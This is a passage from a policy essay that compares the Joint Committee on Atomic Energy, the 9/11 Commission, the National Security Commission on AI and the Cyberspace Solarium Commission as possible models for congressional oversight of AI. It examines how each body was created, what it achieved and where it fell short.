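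In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." The committee plainly wanted more nuclear power, but the charge that it served the industry is weaker. In the 1950s its Democratic majority wanted the government to build many of the reactors because it thought private companies were too slow.

The best defense of the committee is that without it Congress would have known very little about a secret program. Before Symington joined, he had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. Strauss's attempts to withhold information failed largely because Anderson and his colleagues had statutory authority and the staff to use it. Green and Rosenthal thought that under ordinary committees the country would have invested substantially less in atomic energy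 and its technology would have been less advanced.

That defends the committee's effectiveness better than its independence. Its knowledge stayed with its 18 members, and Green and Rosenthal found that they settled many important questions in negotiations with the executive branch instead of in public debate. Having helped make these decisions, the committee was badly placed to investigate them afterward. Representative Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, said in 1960 that members had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Power Magazine blames the blurring of executive and legislative authority for much of the atomic program's later trouble.

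### How it lost its powers

During the 1960s critics attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and the environment. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even supporters of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons.

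Congress had now separated promotion from regulation in the executive branch, but the same joint committee still oversaw both. It was also losing its monopoly on oversight, as the House gave its own Interior Committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear energy in October 1974. The joint committee's members disagreed about whether to turn it into a general energy committee, and some had begun to doubt their commitment to nuclear power.

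House Democrats stripped the committee of its legislative powers in January 1977. Many of them wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to public health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons. Both chambers voted in August to abolish the committee, and the law, signed on September 20, transferred its functions, including its right to information, to ordinary committees (U.S. Congress, 1977). In 2004 the 9/11 Commission proposed a similar committee for intelligence (Roll Call, *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004), but Congress did not create one.

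### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of the joint committee's power came from secrecy. The 1946 act restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing their materials or using those materials for power, unless the AEC decided that publication was safe. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Other legislators could not easily challenge the committee because they could not see the same information.

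Much AI research is public, and private companies hold most of what is secret. A duty to keep a committee "fully and currently informed" works when an agency has the information, but no federal agency has such information about every frontier model. A law creating a joint committee on AI would therefore have to place the duty on the companies or create an agency that could inspect them. The duty is also not enough by itself. The House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same right to information since the 1970s, and the 9/11 Commission still judged intelligence oversight "dysfunctional."

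A larger difference is that in 1946 the government took ownership of all fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs and reactors need) and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Contractors ran some of those plants, but they had to accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety rules. The Joint Committee could therefore oversee atomic energy by overseeing one agency.

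AI companies own their models, whereas the government owned the atomic program in 1946. Contracts could narrow that gap. A member of a congressional commission on China that recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the original had also relied on industry. But a contract for computing or research would not give the government that kind of ownership.

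The arrangement after 1954, in which private companies ran reactors under federal licenses, is closer to what an AI committee would face. By August 1955 five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, and a similarly small number of companies build frontier AI. But the AEC had several years to review each reactor as its owners planned and built it, while AI laboratories release new frontier models every few weeks. Copying a finished model also requires no scarce material that the government could control.

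The power companies also needed the federal government far more than AI companies do. They depended on it for fuel, technical data and protection from lawsuits, and a business conference in 1957 concluded that nuclear power was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. Their dependence gave the joint committee leverage and a reason to promote the industry. AI companies have attracted enormous private investment without such help, so a new committee would have less reason to promote them and less to withhold from a company that resisted.

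Some of the old committee's powers are no longer available, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a law. A new committee could still report bills, the power Slotkin emphasizes, but Green and Rosenthal found that the old one influenced policy mainly by taking part in the executive branch's decisions rather than by legislating.

The politics would be harder to copy than the statute. Most members of Congress in the 1950s knew little about atomic energy and deferred to the committee, whereas dozens of legislators now have their own AI bills, caucuses or proposals. Different parties also never controlled the House and Senate while the committee existed. Its members largely agreed that the country should have more nuclear power, and when they were united, Congress almost always followed them, even against the president. Legislators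 today disagree about whether AI should speed up, slow down or stop for a while, and the members of a joint committee would disagree about this too.

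## The 9/11 Commission

The 9/11 Commission could only advise, but Congress enacted its best-known proposals less than five months after its report. That record explains the commission's appeal as a model for AI policy.

### How Congress created it

The Bush White House first wanted the House and Senate intelligence committees to investigate the attacks, according to WTOP's *9/11 commission’s difficult birth shows the 1/6 panel fight isn’t new* (2021). The committees agreed in February 2002 to conduct a Joint Inquiry, but several legislators expected it to be too narrow. Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, had already introduced a bill for an independent commission. The Senate adopted the bill 90 to 8 in September 2002, days after the administration endorsed the idea in a letter, as McCain (2002) recalled in *Independent Commission to Investigate September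 11 Attacks*.

The two sides still had to agree on terms. McCain said that senior members of the intelligence committees had a written agreement that fall, but it collapsed when House Republican leaders objected. In the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Accuse Bush of 9/11 Deceit*, he hinted that the White House was behind the objection, which a White House spokesman denied.

The dispute was mainly about subpoenas and leadership, according to a report from the time archived by Fox News (2015). President Bush objected to letting five of the ten members issue a subpoena, which would have allowed one party to act alone. His administration also wanted to appoint more than one member. In the final version, a subpoena needed either the agreement of both leaders or six votes, and the president appointed only the chair.

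Bush signed the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* on November 27, 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks. Under the act, the Democratic leader in the Senate chose the vice chair, and each party's leaders in each chamber chose two more members. No party could have more than five seats, and nobody holding federal, state or local office could serve. The commission had 18 months and an initial $3 million. It had to begin with the Joint Inquiry's findings and then investigate whatever that inquiry had missed.

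The commission's first leaders were Henry Kissinger, Bush's choice as chair, and George Mitchell, a former Senate majority leader. Both resigned in less than a month, over possible conflicts of interest according to *Birth of the 9/11 Commission*. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic representative from Indiana, replaced them.

Four other Republicans signed the final report: Fred Fielding, a former White House counsel; Slade Gorton, a former senator; John Lehman, a former Navy secretary; and James Thompson, a former governor of Illinois. The other Democrats were Richard Ben-Veniste, a former Watergate prosecutor; Jamie Gorelick, a former deputy attorney general; Bob Kerrey, a former senator; and Tim Roemer, who had led the House campaign for a commission.

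### How the members reached agreement

The commission worked through the invasion of Iraq and into a presidential election year, and its members had strong party ties. *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States* (Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues, 2014), which the members wrote ten years later, describes how they avoided a split. By their account, Kean and Hamilton made decisions jointly and appeared in the media only together. They hired staff for expertise, without asking about party, and no staff member answered to a particular commissioner. The members settled the facts before discussing recommendations, and went back to those facts when they disagreed.

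Families of the victims also intervened at critical points to get the commission access to witnesses and documents. The commission issued only three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, and never had to go to court over them. These details come from a survey of congressional commissions that Andy Wright introduced on the legal website Just Security. The White House resisted releasing the president's daily intelligence briefings until early 2004. It then let a four-person team read every item the commission had requested and report to the other members.

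The commission held 19 days of hearings and took public testimony from 160 witnesses. Congress extended the deadline, and the commission published a unanimous report on July 22, 2004. The report became a bestseller.

The former commissioners believe that Congress would have acted less urgently on a divided report. They are not neutral judges of their own methods, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission offers some support for their emphasis on party balance. Congress created it in 2009 with almost the same powers as the 9/11 Commission, but Democratic leaders chose six of its ten members and Republican leaders chose four. All four Republican appointees dissented from its report. That commission also had a broader mandate and too little time, so the uneven split may not have been the only cause of the dissents. Still, the Warner–Rounds bill on AI would allow the same six-to-four split.

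### What became law

The commission made 41 recommendations. Its main proposal on intelligence was to split up the overloaded job of the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA, managed the other intelligence agencies and advised the president. A new national intelligence director would take over the last two duties and control the agencies' budgets. The commission also proposed a National Counterterrorism Center, where staff from different agencies would analyze threats and plan operations together.

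Bush created the center by executive order on August 27, 2004. In December he signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which put the center into law and created the post of Director of National Intelligence.

But Congress stripped the new director of meaningful power over budgets and personnel. The Pentagon, whose budget contained much of the intelligence money, had complained that a strong civilian director might neglect support for military operations. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a discussion of Jordan Tama's book of the same name, the political scientist Loch Johnson found this implausible because a president would fire a director who did so. In 2011 Kean and Hamilton called the director's role over budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous."

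After Democrats won both chambers in 2006, they put the commission's remaining proposals in the first House bill of the new Congress. The Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act became law in August 2007. Its requirements included screening cargo on passenger planes and publishing the total intelligence budget each year.

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks, examined what became of the Commission's advice on intelligence and border security. Its findings include the following.

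| Recommendation | What the government did | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national intelligence director | Congress created the post in 2004, with weaker powers | The committee wants the director to have more control over budgets |
| A National Counterterrorism Center | Bush created it, and Congress then put it into law | Operating, but it cannot direct counterterrorism operations |
| Publication of the total intelligence budget | Congress required it in 2007 | In force, with no significant harm to security |
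| Fingerprint or facial checks on foreign travelers as they enter and leave | Congress passed several laws | Exit checks remain incomplete |
| Transfer of the CIA's paramilitary operations to the Pentagon | Both agencies objected, and Congress did not act | The CIA keeps them |
| A joint intelligence committee, or committees that also control spending | Congress did neither | No change |

The commission mostly succeeded where it proposed something new and failed where an existing institution had to give up power. The counterterrorism center took over a smaller body that was only a year old. Other proposals failed because they would have taken control of money from the Pentagon and paramilitary forces from the CIA. The exit checks failed because they are hard to carry out, especially at land borders, even though Congress has supported them repeatedly since 1996.

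### Congress's own oversight

Congress was much less willing to reform itself. It adopted neither the proposed joint intelligence committee nor the commission's alternative, which was to let each chamber's intelligence committee both authorize and fund programs, a combination of powers that no congressional committee has.

In October 2004 the Senate abolished the eight-year term limit for members of its intelligence committee. It also approved an appropriations subcommittee for intelligence but has never set it up. The House created a panel in 2007 to connect its intelligence and spending committees, but dissolved it four years later.

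The commission also asked Congress to consolidate oversight of the new Department of Homeland Security, which reported to 88 committees and subcommittees in 2004. Ten years later Gorton and colleagues counted 92. They called congressional reform their most important unfulfilled recommendation.

The commission had expected resistance, and wrote in its report that "few things are more difficult to change in Washington than congressional committee jurisdiction." Existing chairs kept their jurisdiction even after a national disaster and a unanimous report, which is a bad sign for proposals to put a single powerful committee in charge of AI.

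### Security and civil liberties

The commission had to balance security against civil liberties, much as an AI commission would have to balance safety against progress. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2004) lists a test for government powers among the commission's main recommendations. To keep a power, the executive branch would have to show that the power "actually materially enhances security" and that someone adequately supervises its use. A new board would check whether the government followed its own guidelines on privacy and liberty.

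This test is more useful than saying that the country can have both security and freedom, because it specifies who must prove what. But it depended on a working board, and Congress was slow to provide one. The 2004 act created the board inside the White House, and the 2007 act made it independent. In 2012 Glenn Hastedt, another contributor to the discussion of Tama's book, still described it as "virtually invisible" under both Bush and Obama. In 2014 the former commissioners reported that it was "finally functioning."

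### Crisis, unanimity and lobbying

Three other bodies made related proposals, and comparing them with the commission gives some idea of why it succeeded.

The Aspin-Brown Commission reviewed the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996, when no major crisis was forcing Congress to act. Harold Brown, who led it, told Tama that "we didn't make a big push" to promote the report. Johnson, who worked for the commission, credits it with quieter changes, including closer contact between intelligence officers and policymakers and disclosure of the total intelligence budget, though Congress did not require annual disclosure until 2007. The commission's modest results do not show whether the lack of a crisis or the lack of a lobbying campaign mattered more.

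The Hart-Rudman Commission gives clearer evidence of how a crisis affects whether a commission's proposals are adopted. In January 2001 this Pentagon-sponsored panel, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that a catastrophic terrorist attack on the United States was likely without security reforms, and proposed a homeland security agency. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney declined a briefing, and according to Johnson, the *New York Times* published no articles about the warnings at the time. Lieberman took a strong interest in the agency only after September 11, when he became its main champion in Congress. Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, two days before he signed the one creating the 9/11 Commission.

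The proposal was the same before and after the attacks, so the attacks clearly led to its adoption. It is less certain how much the Hart-Rudman report contributed. Tama argues that the department might not exist if the commission had not suggested it first, but after an attack on that scale, someone else could well have proposed one.

The Joint Inquiry examined the same crisis as the 9/11 Commission. It reported in December 2002 and also recommended a director of national intelligence. But some of its members dissented harshly, and its proposals attracted little public support. Erik Dahl treats it as an example of what does not work.

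The inquiry shows that a crisis alone was not enough. It does not show whether the commission succeeded because its members were unanimous or because they lobbied, since they were unanimous and also lobbied. It may also have helped that the commission had no sitting legislators and reported during a presidential campaign, when candidates had reason to respond.

Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* explains why unanimity might matter. If prominent people from both parties agree on a proposal, other politicians can infer that it is sound and that supporting it is politically safe. The history of the intelligence director fits this explanation. A government report had suggested something similar in 1971, and Hamilton had endorsed the idea before the commission began. The commission added bipartisan support at a time when Congress wanted to pass something.

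The lobbying was mostly improvised. The founding law gave the commission 60 days after its final report to testify, distribute the report and close. Its members kept campaigning with private money, and the victims' families also pressed Congress. Without the members' campaign, nobody from the commission would have been defending its proposals while Congress rewrote them.

### The Markle task force

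Zoë Baird, who wants a commission on AI risk, gives a different account of where the reforms came from. She led the Markle Foundation at the time and co-chaired its task force on national security and information technology. She says the task force produced a blueprint that the 9/11 Commission incorporated and Congress enacted.

This is largely right about information sharing. The task force had proposed a decentralized network through which agencies could find and use each other's information. In its report, the commission praised the design and complained that the government had not acted on it. Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director, had previously directed the task force, which made it easy for the task force's ideas to reach the commission. The 2004 act then required the executive branch to set up a secure "information sharing environment."

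The task force provided a plan for one part of the reform, but the account does not fit the rest of the law. The idea of an intelligence director was much older, and the counterterrorism center grew out of an existing government center.

Information sharing also took much longer to implement than to enact. The House Intelligence Committee found that sharing had "greatly improved" since 2001 but still called it a work in progress. The committee worried that agencies had recently begun publishing more reports that other agencies could not see.

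Baird's example is still useful for AI. A private group with technical expertise can work out a detailed proposal before a commission needs one, and the commission can then give the proposal political support.

### What the reforms achieved

Some scholars think the reforms achieved little. Dahl notes in his review that the political scientist Amy Zegart is skeptical of them. She also examined 12 major commissions and task forces that studied intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the attacks. Most agreed that reorganization was needed, but the government did little about it.

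Tama replies that Zegart uses a stricter standard. She asks whether the government implemented a recommendation, while he asks whether it adopted one. He adds that most of the commissions she studied did not follow a major crisis. His standard is fair to commissions, which usually close before implementation begins. But a country that wants safer AI needs to know whether the advice worked, so Zegart's standard is more relevant for judging the result.

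Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, considers the commission's work flawed and politicized and argues that it mainly served to blame the intelligence agencies. If he is right, the commission's unanimity and popularity made matters worse by helping to pass a law based on a mistaken diagnosis.

The House Intelligence Committee was much more positive, concluding that the recommendations the government adopted had "largely proven successful" in helping to prevent another attack on the scale of September 11. It acknowledged that luck, alert citizens and foreign police deserved some of the credit, but it had no way to measure how much.

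The review also describes the kind of failure the reforms were meant to prevent. In December 2009 a man tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. Analysts at both the CIA and the new counterterrorism center had access to information about him beforehand, but nobody combined it.

The committee still supports having an intelligence director, but it found that presidents often rely on the head of the CIA instead. It also found that the director's office had grown far beyond the small staff the commission wanted. In August 2025 the director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, announced deep cuts to the office. The cuts would eliminate most of a weapons of mass destruction center that Congress had created in 2004 on the commission's advice.

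## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which worked from 2019 to 2021, did much of the work of promoting its proposals in advance, whereas the 9/11 Commission's members had to improvise a campaign after their report came out. NSCAI wrote draft statutes, delivered the first of them while Congress was preparing a defense bill, and stayed open for seven months after its final report.

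Congress created the commission in the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which became law in August 2018. Congress told it to consider how the United States could "advance the development" of AI to meet its security and defense needs, and to review nine subjects. These included ethics and, according to The Cipher Brief, the risks of military AI, such as violations of the laws of war and the escalation of conflicts.

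The chair and the senior minority member of six congressional committees each chose one commissioner, so each party filled six of the 15 seats. The defense secretary chose two more commissioners and the commerce secretary chose one. According to NSCAI, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, picked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who became chair. Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, picked the vice chair, former deputy defense secretary Robert Work. Mark Warner, now a sponsor of the proposed commission on AI and jobs, picked Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies.

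Four commissioners held senior jobs at companies that sell cloud computing: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The rest included scientists, a university president, investors and former officials. The commission's charter estimated a budget of $5 million a year and a staff of 26.

### Writing for the defense bill

In January 2019, two months before its first full meeting, the commission received advice from Jordan Tama, the political scientist who had studied the 9/11 Commission, and a co-author. *What Makes Commissions Successful* (Tama and Kirchhoff 2019) summarized the lessons of research on earlier commissions.

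The commission chose to give advice before its final report. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came out in March, soon after the president's budget request, while Congress was working on the next year's defense and spending bills. The commissioners wrote that waiting another year "will not serve the national interest." They chose proposals they considered urgent, foundational or "ripe for action."

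The document had three parts, which different people in Congress could use separately:

- **Memos.** Each subject, such as research or hiring, had a memo that could stand alone.
- **A funding table.** For most items it named an agency and a sum, and said whether the money should be new or come out of the agency's existing budget. The sums ran from $597 million for a Pentagon microelectronics program to $500,000 for bonuses to employees who referred AI experts for jobs.
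- **Draft statutory text.** The staff wrote it "primarily for the purposes of the National Defense Authorization Act" and left the final wording to legislators and their attorneys.

The House drew heavily on the commission's document. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, lists eight consecutive sections of the House's fiscal 2021 defense bill that match subjects in the document. They include training for human resources staff, workspaces for employees awaiting security clearances, and a trial of hiring people based on their past work.

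Later in 2020 the commission approved a second batch of 35 recommendations, unanimously according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. It also kept in touch with the legislators who would write the bill. In September four commissioners presented *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020) to a House subcommittee led by Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican. Defense Daily reported that both later sponsored recommendations from the commission.

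The commissioners approved the 756-page final report, which included draft bills and executive orders, on March 1, 2021. Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, told Defense Daily that the commission had about six months to promote it and see agencies carry out the "low-hanging fruit." The founding law would have closed the commission in October 2020, but Congress let it continue until October 2021. That gave it far more time to promote its report than the 9/11 Commission had.

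### From a draft to a statute

One of the March 2020 proposals was a steering committee on emerging technology. The commission thought the Pentagon was adopting AI too slowly, partly because no one senior enough was pushing for it. It wanted three top officials from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to run the committee together.

Congress provided for a steering committee in the fiscal 2021 defense act and rewrote that section a year later. Both texts are in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) and *FY2022 NDAA, Section 216*.

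| | Commission's draft, March 2020 | Fiscal 2021 act | Fiscal 2022 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | The law itself creates the committee | The defense secretary "may" create it | The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence "may jointly" create it |
| Leaders | Deputy defense secretary, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, principal deputy director of national intelligence | None named | The three officials in the draft |
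| Other members | Pentagon and intelligence officials whom the leaders choose | Pentagon officials only | Pentagon and intelligence officials |
| Staff | Both agencies must supply it | No provision | No provision |
| End date | None | October 1, 2024 | October 1, 2025 |

Congress kept the name and most of the duties but made the committee optional, so the defense secretary could comply with the law without forming it. Congress also left out the intelligence agencies, which were half of the original idea, and only added them back in a second defense bill. Some changes were improvements. Under the enacted version, the committee would consider whether particular weapons programs should change and whether the Pentagon has enough money and staff for its research, which is more specific than anything in the draft.

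A proposal about the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for spreading the use of AI, followed a similar course. The commission wanted the center's director to report permanently to the defense secretary or deputy secretary. By June, the idea was in a House subcommittee's draft (Breaking Defense, 2020). The final act had the director report to the deputy secretary for two years, after which the deputy could choose to continue the arrangement.

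### How much became law

The largest figure in circulation for the commission's effect on legislation is wrong. The Batch's newsletter article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) says the commission's recommendations went into "over 190 laws" in 2021 and credits Wired. The Wired article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), doesn't contain that figure. It reports the commission's own count of 19 recommendations in the defense act that Congress passed in December 2020. A former commission spokesperson also gave The Batch the number 19. The commission put the figure at "over 19" when it announced its closure, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October*. The Batch's "over 190" is probably "over 19" with an extra zero.

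The commission was therefore counting recommendations in a single law, which took effect on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. Few separate AI bills could have survived a veto.

The count does not show how closely the law followed the advice. Wired counts the AI center's reporting line among the 19, although Congress guaranteed it for only two years. The count also cannot be turned into a success rate, because the two batches from 2020 contained at least 65 recommendations, but some were for agencies and needed no law.

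Many of the recommendations that succeeded were small, such as a training course for recruiters. The commission had deliberately started with proposals that were ready for action, and these gave few people a reason to oppose them, unlike the 9/11 Commission's hardest proposals.

*FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*, a review by Rasser, Brent and colleagues (2021) at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, credits the commission with several more provisions in that year's defense act. These include new career paths for digital specialists and a Pentagon officer to recruit them.

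That act also addressed a weakness of most commissions: no one is required to respond to their recommendations. Under ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, the defense secretary had to report to Congress every year for two years on each recommendation that concerned the Pentagon. The reports had to give a timetable and the resources required for each recommendation the secretary planned to adopt, and explain why the secretary would not adopt the others. The secretary also had to brief the defense committees on progress and spending. These requirements applied only to the Defense Department, but they continued after the commission closed.

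Some changes did not require legislation. The commission's spokesperson told The Batch that the State Department had created a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. Government auditors then found that the department had not explained how the bureau would avoid interfering with another agency with a similar mission.

The more ambitious proposals did worse. The fiscal 2022 act did not create the U.S. Digital Service Academy, a proposed school to train technologists for government, and one of the think tank's reviewers complained that hardly anyone was discussing it. Another reviewer wanted stronger measures to recruit talent and more money for AI research infrastructure.

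Money was a particular problem because the defense bill could not supply it. In March 2020 the commission had asked Congress to double civilian AI research funding to $2 billion in a single year. It insisted on new money, which meant persuading the appropriations committees to raise the budgets of the National Science Foundation and other civilian agencies. Its defense proposals were easier to accept because most moved money within the Pentagon's existing budget.

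### Safety, testing and ethics

One of the commission's seven guiding principles was that "ethics and strategic necessity are compatible with one another." In practice, the commission usually recommended safeguards that would also help the government adopt AI faster.

Testing is the clearest example. Two of the commission's six research priorities were machine learning that keeps working in adverse conditions and better ways to test AI systems. The commission also wanted $50 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, to develop testing standards and measure what AI systems can and cannot do. These are safety measures, but the commission justified the $50 million as a way to reduce companies' compliance costs and build the trust "needed to expedite technology adoption."

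Its first batch also included a plan for the standards agency to work with the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the FBI to decide what those agencies should document about every AI system they built or bought. The records would cover the data's source and intended use, the model's test results, and how the parts of the system depended on each other. Agencies would then write these requirements into their contracts.

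The commission also asked all four to check whether they had the ethical, legal and technical expertise to buy AI responsibly, but in the fiscal 2021 act Congress required only the Pentagon to do so.

The final report went further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had sued the commission, acknowledged that the report proposed several important safeguards on the government's use of AI. Agencies would have to assess the risks of AI systems, which an independent auditor would also examine. The civil liberties board that grew out of the 9/11 Commission's report would gain power to oversee AI, and a task force would recommend legal restrictions.

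EPIC complained that the commission left the restrictions themselves to someone else. EPIC had told the commission that it "cannot simply kick the can down the road." Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, told Wired that the report offered no comprehensive privacy law and no concrete rights for people whom AI harms. Wired reported in November 2021 that Congress was considering two of the commission's stronger safeguards for the next defense bill. One would have put a full-time senior official in charge of responsible AI in each national security agency and military service. The other would have required privacy and civil liberties assessments for AI systems that affect people in the United States. The think tank's review of the finished act mentioned neither safeguard.

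The commission took military risks seriously. It found that AI would probably "increase the pace and automation of warfare across the board," and Klare (2021) drew attention to its warnings in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. But the commission declined to endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. According to The Batch, it supported developing these weapons for use when a commander authorizes them and international law allows them.

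Other critics objected to the commission's assumptions. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whom Hendrix (2021) interviewed in *AI and National Security*, wrote that the report rested on six unexamined premises. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, had joined other research groups in a comment urging the commission to treat national security as broader than military advantage.

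These criticisms are fair, but Congress bears much of the responsibility, because it asked the commission how to advance AI for defense and the commission answered that question. The commission's proposals on testing and documentation applied to AI that the government builds, buys or uses. They would not have specified what a company should test before releasing a model to the public, which is the main question about frontier AI in 2026. The commission also closed more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

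### Commissioners with a stake in the advice

Oracle, Google, Microsoft and Amazon competed for Pentagon contracts, including a $10 billion cloud computing project. Schmidt left the board of Google's parent company in 2019 but later invested in Rebellion Defense, a military contractor. The commission then advised the Pentagon to build a platform for AI projects with services from "a pool of vetted cloud companies," and to automate its office work with commercial AI.

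Meredith Whittaker of New York University, who had helped organize protests against military work while at Google, told Wired that the commission was "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body." She thought its advice could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

Bajraktari replied that legislators and agencies had appointed the 15 commissioners, most of whom did not come from the technology industry, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign allies. Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had filed the required ethics forms and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed them. Horvitz said that all the commissioners had been committed to the national interest. VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Moore abstained from voting on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest.

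Bajraktari was right about the numbers, but his reply doesn't resolve the concern about conflicts of interest. A third of the members, including the chair, were current or former executives of four companies that stood to gain from the commission's advice. Outside experts could comment but not vote. Abstaining from the vote on a chapter also does little to offset months of earlier influence over its contents.

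Still, a conflict of interest doesn't prove that the advice was bad. For example, the commission proposed a National AI Research Resource to give academics cloud access to computing power and government data. Cloud companies could profit from it, but 22 universities, led by Stanford, called for something similar in the same month because researchers could not afford the computing they needed.

The Warner–Rounds bill's rule against appointing people with a financial interest would probably have excluded most of these executives. The commission would have lost some of its technical knowledge, but it could have obtained that knowledge by taking testimony from them instead.

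Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organization with a similar purpose. Bajraktari became its chief executive and Work joined its board. The project could continue to promote the commission's ideas, as the 9/11 commissioners had done for theirs with private money, but it had no official standing and none of the disclosure duties that courts had imposed on the commission.

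### Closed meetings and the lawsuit

In its first year the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, none of them open to the public. EPIC asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019 after the commission and the Pentagon failed to comply.

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Judge Trevor McFadden (2019) ruled that the commission was an agency and had to follow the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to hand over existing records on request. The case also concerned the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records as they go.

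The commission then argued that it could not be subject to both. McFadden rejected this in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), calling the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting," and ordered the commission to open its meetings. It held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020 (EPIC, 2020). The two sides settled the case a year later.

The order came after the commission had published its first recommendations, so the public could not watch it develop several of the proposals that Congress enacted that winter. The commission later named "the importance of transparency" in its final report as one of two principles behind its work, which is hard to reconcile with its position in court.

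The documents EPIC obtained included emails from several commissioners, working group papers, and an internal report that described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI while criticizing China's use of it. They also showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure and that lawyers had reviewed his financial interests, but the government blacked out the details, so the public could not learn what those interests were.

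The NSCAI offers only limited evidence on whether privacy helps members compromise, as supporters of closed meetings argue. Its members reached consensus on the final report after seven months of public meetings, so openness did not prevent agreement. But they had already worked together in private for more than a year, and Congress had given them a goal that few of them were likely to dispute.

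## The cyberspace and biotechnology commissions

Congress put serving legislators on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, but not on the AI commission. These legislators could introduce their commissions' recommendations as bills themselves. The cyberspace commission reported in March 2020 and the biotechnology commission in April 2025. There is an unusually long record of what happened to the cyberspace commission's advice, because its former staff have scored every recommendation each year since 2021.

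### The cyberspace commission

Congress asked the Cyberspace Solarium Commission for a strategy to defend the country in cyberspace. The commission is named after a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for different strategies toward the Soviet Union.

Senator Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, co-led the commission. Two of the other 12 members were also legislators: Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and Representative Jim Langevin, whose subcommittee heard testimony from the AI commission. Four were senior officials from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. The remaining six came from outside the government and included the chief executive of a large electricity company and Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National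 Security Agency.

The March 2020 report made 82 recommendations based on a strategy of "layered cyber deterrence," which meant influencing how other countries behave, making attacks less rewarding, and punishing those who attack anyway. The staff also wrote more than 50 legislative proposals. King, Gallagher and Langevin all sat on the armed services committees, which write the NDAA.

By the commission's own count, the fiscal 2021 NDAA included about 25 of its recommendations. The best known created a National Cyber Director in the White House to coordinate cyber policy across agencies, and Inglis became the first. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, traces several others to the same law:

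- It gave particular agencies legal responsibility for managing risks in each sector of critical infrastructure, such as energy or water.
- It required a national cyber exercise every two years and a review of whether the military had enough cyber forces.
- It created an office where the government and companies could plan their cyber defenses together.
- It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defense, a limited subpoena power. CISA has since used it to contact more than 3,000 organizations about vulnerable industrial equipment that they had connected to the internet.

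The subpoena power produced a result that outsiders can count, but other provisions achieved less. For example, Congress required a plan for keeping the economy running after a major attack. The Biden administration delivered one in 2023 but, Ma writes, largely dismissed legislators' concerns that existing emergency plans were inadequate.

The National Cyber Director's office can review agencies' cyber budgets but cannot change them, a weakness much like that of the intelligence director whom Congress created after the 9/11 Commission's report. The office also has no mandate to reconcile the conflicting security rules that different regulators impose on companies.

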